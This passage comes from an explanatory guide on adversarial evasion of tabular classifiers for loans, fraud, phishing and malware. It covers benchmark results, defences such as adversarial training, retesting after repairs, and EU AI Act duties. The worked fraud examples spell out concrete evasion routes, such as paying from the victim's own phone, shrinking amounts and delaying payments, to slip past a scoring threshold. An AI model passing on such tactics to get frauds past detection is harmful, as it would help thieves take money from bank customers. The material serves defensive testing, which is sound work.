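| Intensive care (WiDS) | 72.3% to 79.8% | 5.3% to 60.9% | RLN | TabNet |
| Botnets (CTU) | 95.1% to 97.8% | 0.0% to 95.3% | STG and TabTransformer | TabNet |
| Malware | 93.0% to 99.0% | 93.0% to 97.0% | TabNet | STG |

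On the loan data, the networks were within about three percentage points of one another before the attack and more than 50 points apart afterwards. RLN was the most robust network on the intensive-care data and the least robust on the loan data, so a network's robustness on one dataset does not reliably predict its robustness on another.

Choosing a model by its ordinary performance could mean choosing one that is easier to evade. TabNet had the highest AUC of the five networks on the loans, the phishing addresses and the botnet traffic, but after the attack it caught only 0.4%, 11.0% and 0.0% of the bad cases, respectively. STG had the lowest AUC on the loans and the phishing data but was the most robust on both. On the loans, the two models' AUCs differed only slightly, at 0.722 for TabNet and 0.709 for STG.

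Simonetto and colleagues call all the malware models completely robust. However, CAA usually tests about 10,000 changed versions of each record, which is few for files with more than 24,000 features, so a longer search might find evasions.

An attack that ignored the validity rules did not reveal these weaknesses. The benchmark counts an impossible record as a failed attempt, so RLN still caught 68.3% of the bad cases in the loan data, the same share as before the attack. RLN caught none of them when the attack followed the rules.

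#### The effect of extra training data

*TabularBench* also tests data augmentation, which adds artificial rows to the training data. Five of its methods use a generative model, and a simpler one, Cutmix, mixes the features of two real rows from the same class. The effect on robustness could be large even when ordinary accuracy stayed the same. These are the results for one network, VIME, on the botnet data:

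| Source of the extra rows | Caught before the attack | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| TableGAN | 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Cutmix | 95.1% | 35.0% |
| WGAN | 95.3% | 22.9% |

A developer looking only at the first column of figures would see no reason to prefer one version over another. No method was best everywhere, and Cutmix often did better than the generative models.

#### When accuracy does predict robustness

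Among models trained on the loans in the ordinary way, the correlation between the shares caught before and after an attack was 0.15. Among models trained on attacked records, it was 0.76. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that, after such training, models that perform better before an attack also tend to perform better after one.

This correlation may partly reflect how readily each model refuses loans. Both figures cover only bad loans, so a model that refuses more applicants tends to do better on both. One version of STG, trained on attacked records and artificial rows, still caught 81.2% of the bad loans after the attack, but only 26.6% of the loans it refused were bad. Going by its published figures, it refused about 63% of all applicants. Another version caught 12.1% after the attack, largely because it refused few loans even before it. A lender would have to compare the two versions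 at the same refusal rate before treating the first as more robust.

### Models that read labelled examples

The 2025 study *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gave the attacker the most favourable conditions. The attacker knew the weights and example rows of TabPFNv2 or TabICL, but could change only the record being classified. Under the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), both models were about as easy to evade as older models.

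Giving the models more example rows didn't reliably make them harder to evade. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows changed the results little in most cases, and on the loan data it made TabPFNv2 easier to evade. On the phishing data, when the evolutionary search ran for 200 generations instead of 50, the share of phishing addresses that each model caught fell by more than half.

The study proposes a defence that changes the example rows and leaves the weights alone:

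1. Divide the example rows into five parts.
2. Treat one part as new records, with the other four as the examples, and search for changes that make the model misclassify them.
3. Put the changed rows back among the examples with their original labels.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, then divide the rows differently and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Each search starts again from the original version of a row, so the changes don't accumulate beyond the limit. The researchers compared this with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using attacked records. Both defences used CAA to produce the changed rows, and the table shows the share of bad cases caught under a new CAA attack:

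| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Changed example rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the example rows lowered accuracy on unaltered records by at most about two percentage points. Many altered records still evaded the model, and on each dataset at least one conventional network trained on attacked records did better. On the loan dataset, for instance, TabTransformer caught 69.9% under attack.

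The defence was much less effective when it used rows changed by the weaker attack, CAPGD. TabPFNv2 then caught 94.7% of the phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Testing the defended model only with CAPGD would have missed this weakness.

The defence also assumes that each changed row keeps its true label. This is reasonable for a phishing address that still leads to the same fraudulent site. But reducing a loan's amount or changing its term might affect whether the borrower repays, and the model would then learn from a wrongly labelled example.

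### How far the results apply to deployed systems

These results show that small changes to a record can mislead many kinds of model. How often an attacker could exploit this depends on the rest of the system.

#### What the attacker knows

The study of foundation models measured the effect of the attacker's knowledge while keeping the data and the target the same. In its transfer tests, the attacker built surrogates from different sets of example rows. For TabPFNv2 on the loans, the shares caught imply these success rates:

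| Example rows the attacker has | Bad loans caught | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | – |
| A tenth of the target's rows | 46.0% | 23% |
| 10,000 rows drawn from the same full dataset | 32.6% | 45% |
| Exactly the target's rows | 9.2% | 85% |

An outsider would not normally have a lender's own customer records, though an employee might, so the 85% is a poor estimate of the risk from outsiders. Even the two weaker attackers in the table had real loans with the same features and known outcomes, data that many applicants could not get.

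Attackers may also not know how a company computes its features. *TabularBench* describes a pipeline that adds some features internally and quarantines any record that breaks a known relation between features. An attacker who changes only some of the related fields may therefore trigger an alarm instead of causing a wrong decision.

#### Queries and review

CoEvA2 could evaluate up to 400,000 changed versions of a single overdraft request, about as many requests as the bank's system had processed in 30 months. The bank could run this search on its own computers, but an attacker could not send that many requests through a customer's account unnoticed and would need a surrogate model, as in the test of the live fraud system.

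Human review would not have stopped the successful evasions, because neither the overdraft system nor the live fraud system sent approved cases to review. Review mainly makes failed attempts worse for the attacker. It would be more useful against evasion if staff also reviewed a random sample of approvals.

A low success rate is not necessarily reassuring either. At 8.45%, an attacker would need to try about 12 refused requests on average to find one that can be altered so that the model accepts it. That would seriously hinder someone with one account, but not a gang with hundreds.

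#### Differences in the models and data

The type of model could explain much of the difference between the 8.45% and the results for research models. The bank used a random forest, and in the 2021 tests by Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA did much worse against random forests than against a neural network. The 8.45% therefore doesn't establish that working systems are generally more robust than research models.

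How well the target model separates the classes also matters. The bank's forest had an AUC of 0.88, while none of the *TabularBench* loan models exceeded 0.723. Models that separate good and bad loans this poorly probably give many of them scores near the threshold, where a small change is enough to flip the decision. The loan data also contains only loans that Lending Club approved, which leaves out the applicants a lender would most want to refuse.

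The test on the intensive-care data measures how sensitive the models are to small changes. It provides little evidence about the risk of deliberate evasion, because it is hard to see who would alter a patient's measurements to make a model predict survival.

### Evidence of evasion in practice

In both the overdraft study and the live payment test, researchers played the attacker with the company's knowledge, so neither documents an attack by a real criminal. The 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues review are academic papers that introduce or apply attacks, so their number reflects how much research has been done, not how often such attacks happen.

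The evidence that people change their records by hand is stronger. Spammers added innocent words to their messages, mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers, and people with poor credit paid to share someone else's credit history. They only had to know or guess what the decision-maker looked for, and didn't need the model's weights or a search algorithm. A test that makes simple changes to one or two fields may therefore be closer to current practice than a search with thousands of queries, even if it finds fewer weaknesses.

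Little has been published, partly because companies have good reasons to withhold information. The bank did not allow the researchers to name its features, and Cartella and colleagues published only the final counts from the live system because details could have helped criminals. A company that discovered a real attack would have the same reasons for secrecy.

Companies may also fail to recognise such attacks. A successful evasion enters the database as a legitimate payment or an approved loan. If the customer later complains or the borrower stops paying, the case looks like any other mistake by the model. The record doesn't show whether someone searched for a weakness, copied a trick from another fraudster or got lucky.

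Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that the bank could look for attacks by running its existing model alongside a version trained on CoEvA2's evasions. If the existing model approves an overdraft and the retrained one refuses it, they consider the request "likely to be an adversarial example". That seems too strong, since two models can disagree about honest requests, but the disagreements would give investigators a much shorter list to check.

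## Repairing a weakness and testing again

The 200 frauds that got past the bank's model in the test were worth $165,000. Many of them exploit the same weakness, so the tester sorts them into groups before anyone changes the model.

### Which weaknesses to repair first

Suppose the tester groups the payments by the cheapest change that works for each one:

| Cheapest change that works | Payments | Thief's cost per payment | Total taken, after costs |
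|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from a known device | 80 | $40 | $149,800 |
| Make the payment smaller | 80 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Wait until the next day | 40 | $10 | $3,600 |

The known device and the smaller amount are equally serious by number of payments, but the known device accounts for 93% of the money, so it is the first weakness to repair. The bank may decide to tolerate the weakness to smaller amounts, since any usable threshold lets some small frauds through.

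Closing the device route may save less than the full $149,800. If another route that costs the thief $60 also works for 30 of those 80 payments, the thief will switch to it. The log should therefore record every route that works for a payment, even though the grouping uses only the cheapest.

Next, the tester looks for the cause of each weakness, because the cause largely determines which repair can work:

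| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies the field | An applicant states a false income | Nothing outside the application confirms the value | Verify it |
| The feature is easy to game | The thief uses the victim's phone | The new value is true, but the payment is still fraud | Cap or drop the feature, or add a second check |
| Gap in the training data | A burst of payments from a very old account | Few training frauds resemble the evading records | Collect or create such records |
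| Model artefact | The tree ensemble passes payments of $510 to $530 but flags those on either side | No fact about payments explains the gap | Monotonic constraint |

The last two causes are hard to separate, because models often behave oddly where they had little training data. Retraining with a different random seed can help. If the gap moves or disappears, it probably doesn't reflect a real pattern in the data.

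### Repairs and what they cost

**Verifying inputs** makes records harder for an attacker to falsify and doesn't require changing the model. A lender can check stated income against payslips, though this takes staff time and delays honest applicants. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) recommends such checks alongside retraining, especially for features that strongly influence the model. The check has to involve something the attacker lacks, so texting a code to the victim's phone won't stop a thief who has the phone.

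**Dropping a feature** stops attackers from exploiting it, but the model also loses the information it provided. If the bank removes the 25 points for a new device, the thief's $900 payment scores 52 from any device and goes through without the thief having to change it. To catch it, the bank would have to lower its threshold to 52, which would also flag honest payments from known devices that score between 52 and 60.

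**Capping a feature** keeps part of its value. In the payment model, the deduction for account age grows without limit, which lets a thief make a burst of payments from an old account. The table compares caps for an account 2,000 days old. The honest purchase is the only payment of its day:

| Largest deduction allowed | Thief's $300 payments before one is flagged | Honest $2,500 purchase from a new phone |
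|---|---|---|
| No cap (100 points here) | 17 | Goes through, with 15 points |
| 70 points | 14 | Goes through, with 45 points |
| 20 points | 7 | Flagged, with 95 points |

A cap of 70 flags the fifteenth payment, which exposed the fault, but the thief still steals $4,200. The stricter cap halves the loss but also blocks a loyal customer who has bought a new phone.

**Monotonic constraints** remove dips such as the one between $510 and $530. If the constrained tree gives 25 points to every amount from $250 to just under $1,000, the largest payment the thief can make that day from the new device falls from $529.99 to $249.99. But a $300 payment from a new device on an account with no other payments that day now scores 55 instead of 60, so a fraud that the old model caught goes through. An honest $600 payment in the same situation gets 5 more points from the `sum24` tree than the $300 payment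 does, so its score rises from 55 to 60 and the bank flags it.

The bank could leave the score unchanged and add a second check on borderline cases. If it asked for a fingerprint whenever a payment scored from 45 to 59, it would stop the thief's 52-point payment. Every honest customer in that range would also have to pass the check, so the bank should count how many there are before choosing the range.

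**Filling a gap in the data** can also go wrong. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues added artificial rows generated by CTGAN to the botnet data. The VIME network trained on this data flagged nearly every connection, including harmless ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify attacked records correctly. Written as a formula, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

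average over training records of [ max ℓ(h_θ(x\*), y) ], with x\* in 𝓕(x, y)

Here 𝓕(x, y) is the set of records the attacker could produce from x, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's output h_θ(x\*) is when the correct class is y. The maximum stands for the attacker's best change. No search is certain to find it, so training uses the best one it does find. For a neural network, the procedure is:

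1. Take a batch of training records with known labels.
2. Attack some of them, using the model as it currently stands.
3. Discard or repair invalid records, and give each remaining one its correct label.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its errors on the changed and unchanged records together.
5. Repeat with another batch, attacking the updated model.

Step 5 matters because evasions of the old model may no longer work on the new one. Step 3 matters just as much, because if a loan applicant's true label has changed and the developer keeps the old label, training produces excess invariance. Tree ensembles don't allow small adjustments, so developers usually retrain them on a dataset with evasions added.

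Training a standard linear classifier corrects each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the feature's value. In the payment model, `new_device` is 0 when the thief pays from the victim's phone, so that record does not change the feature's weight. Training instead raises the weights on the amount and the number of payments. Large payments that honest customers make from their own phones lower those weights again. If these payments look like the thief's in the remaining features, more training will not separate them.

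#### Large gains and a collapse in 2024

In their 2024 work on the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks against PGD, a simpler gradient attack, and then tested them with CAA. On the phishing data, every network caught more under attack. The last column, calculated from the precision and recall published in *TabularBench*, gives the share of legitimate addresses that each network blocked when nobody was attacking:

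| Network | Phishing caught under CAA | Legitimate addresses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 6% → 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 6% → 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7% → 8% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9% → 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5% → 59% |

TabTransformer gained 47.8 percentage points with little downside. TabNet gained 80.8, but it then labelled about four in five addresses as phishing, when only half were. A test on phishing addresses alone would have missed these false alarms and ranked TabNet first.

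On the Lending Club loans, some networks failed in the opposite direction:

| Network | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under CAA | All loans classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 63.3% → 59.0% | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 64.5% → 65.1% | 0.714 → 0.713 |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% | 0.709 → 0.679 |
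| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 65.6% → 79.9% | 0.722 → 0.656 |

Simonetto and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 15.6% for STG, but this figure covers only bad loans. Accuracy on all loans rose, because the retrained network approved almost everyone and four in five borrowers repaid. A lender tracking overall accuracy would have thought the network had improved.

STG's AUC fell only slightly, so it still ranked borrowers almost as well as before. Much of the collapse probably comes from scores that shifted relative to the threshold, and a lower threshold might catch many of the bad loans it now misses. The model would then need a new attack test, since the 12.1% applies only to the old threshold.

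If a bank drops a feature from its classifier, an attacker who knows this still can't change the score through that feature. *TabularBench* is therefore too sweeping about tabular data when it describes defences built on adversarial training as the only reliable ones and says that attackers who know about the others defeat them.

#### Several attacks on peer-to-peer loans

The September 2026 study by Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether training against one attack helps against others. It used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer for tabular data. The attacks could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode.

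FGSM takes one gradient step of fixed size, and PGD takes 40 smaller ones. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise pushes some values to their minimum or maximum without using the model at all. For each defence, the researchers mixed 80% unchanged loans with 20% attacked ones. The table shows the share of defaults that the transformer caught. PGD is missing from the columns because its results match FGSM's to within 0.1 points:

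| Training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| Against FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Against PGD | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| Against DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Against salt-and-pepper | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| Against all four | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The figures around 95% can't represent real robustness. After training against FGSM, the transformer caught 94.4% of the attacked defaults but only 68.4% of the untouched ones, so the attack made defaults easier to detect. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the features by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. The share of good loans approved is exactly the same with and without these attacks. This suggests that only the defaults were shifted, in which case the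 shift would be a very easy clue that a loan was a default.

If borrowers can choose among the attacks or make no change, the lowest detection rate in each row is the most that model can achieve. The ordinary transformer therefore catches at most 50.5% of defaults, and the one trained against all four attacks catches at most 72.8%. Mixed training is a real improvement, but it is barely better than training against PGD alone, at 71.6%, so the case for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The 50.5% figure is uncertain, because an average over further splits of the data put it at 60.2%.

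In Niewzwaag and colleagues' study, overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6% after training against FGSM, but detection of defaults in unperturbed records fell by 7.5 points. They report little loss of ordinary performance, but defaults usually cost a lender more than lost customers do, and overall accuracy doesn't account for that difference.

The same general pattern appeared on a smaller set of loans from the marketplace Prosper. However, the attacks didn't fully enforce the rules that real applications obey, and the study left out lenders' verification. The Lending Club models also reached an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.72 in *TabularBench* on loans from the same lender. That gap is large enough to justify checking whether some column reveals the outcome.

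### The retest

Rerunning all the old evasions is the part of the retest that takes the least work. Any that still work are enough to show that the repair has failed. If none work, the bank knows only that it has blocked those particular records.

The tester then attacks the repaired model again, with a search adapted to the repair. Suppose the bank has added the fingerprint check for scores from 45 to 59. The old evasion scores 52, so the check stops it. The tester now searches for scores below 45, because a search for any score below 60 may keep finding payments like that one and lead the tester to conclude that the repair works. The new search finds that the thief can use the victim's phone and also wait until 1 p.m. the next day. The full $900 payment then scores 37 and goes through without a check. The thief makes $850, only $10 less than before the repair.

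Other repairs need other adaptations:

| Repair | What the new attack should try |
|---|---|
| Verifying a field | False values in the fields that remain unverified |
| Dropping a feature | Other features that carry similar information |
| Capping a feature | Several smaller payments that each stay below the threshold |
| Monotonic constraint | Changes to several features at once |
| Adversarial training | Searches that training didn't use, and larger budgets |

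Testing at larger distance limits matters because training may protect a model only against changes of the size it has seen. On the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues found that the adversarially trained TabNet caught 91.8% at a distance limit of 0.5 but none at a limit of 5. A version also trained on artificial rows stayed above 40%. A limit of 5 may allow changes that no real phisher could make, so the tester should check whether the successful changes are feasible before treating the drop as a real weakness.

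The retest also needs frauds that the developers did not use in the repair. If they trained the model on evasions of the original 800 payments, good results on those payments may only show that the model has memorised them.

Finally, the tester checks that the repaired model still responds to changes that should matter. An applicant who loses their job should still be refused, and one who has really repaid a debt should still benefit. The must-change rules cover these cases. The tester also runs the model on unaltered legitimate records to see whether it blocks too many. The retrained TabNet blocked more than half of them. To compare the original and repaired models fairly, the tester can set their thresholds so that both block the same share of honest customers, then compare how many altered fraud records each catches.

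### When to test again

A result applies to one version of the system, so the tester should repeat the test whenever the bank retrains the model or changes the threshold, the feature code or the separate rules. The tester should also repeat it when a tabular foundation model is given new example rows. After a small change, it may be enough to retry the old evasions and run a short search, but a new type of model needs the whole test.

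Attackers can change even when the system stays the same. If access to a known device becomes cheaper, attacks that used to lose money become profitable. A new fraud pattern or a newly published attack is also a reason to test. Since the bank won't hear of every such change, it makes sense to test on a regular schedule as well.

Retraining on recent payments is risky because successful evasions are labeled legitimate until someone reports them. A model trained on those labels learns to approve similar evasions, so investigators should correct any labels they can before each retraining.

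### What the law requires and what is only guidance

The European Union's AI Act will make protection against evasion a legal duty for some of these models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

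The article doesn't specify a test, an attack or a pass mark. Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to publish accuracy under attack. It also refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, which may or may not include a loan applicant who types a false income into the lender's own form. The false income itself could well be an input designed to cause a mistake. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer agreement between the terms used in law and in machine-learning research.

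None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The duty will therefore apply to a consumer loan model but probably not to the payment model.

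A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a model to repair a weakness might count as such a change, but the regulation doesn't specify whether routine retraining does. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Providers of high-risk systems must also keep a plan and a system for monitoring their products after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The monitoring duty gives a lender a reason to schedule retests, although it doesn't prescribe attack tests.

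Technical standards should eventually supply more detail. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management. The others are still in development.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary. It gives testers shared terms for describing an attack, such as evasion or white-box access, and discusses defences, including adversarial training. It doesn't certify models or set an acceptable attack success rate. The *Article 15* guidance from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, isn't binding either. It suggests completed and recorded robustness test reports as evidence of compliance. A lender that has logged its attacks, repairs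 and retests will already have most of the material for such a report.
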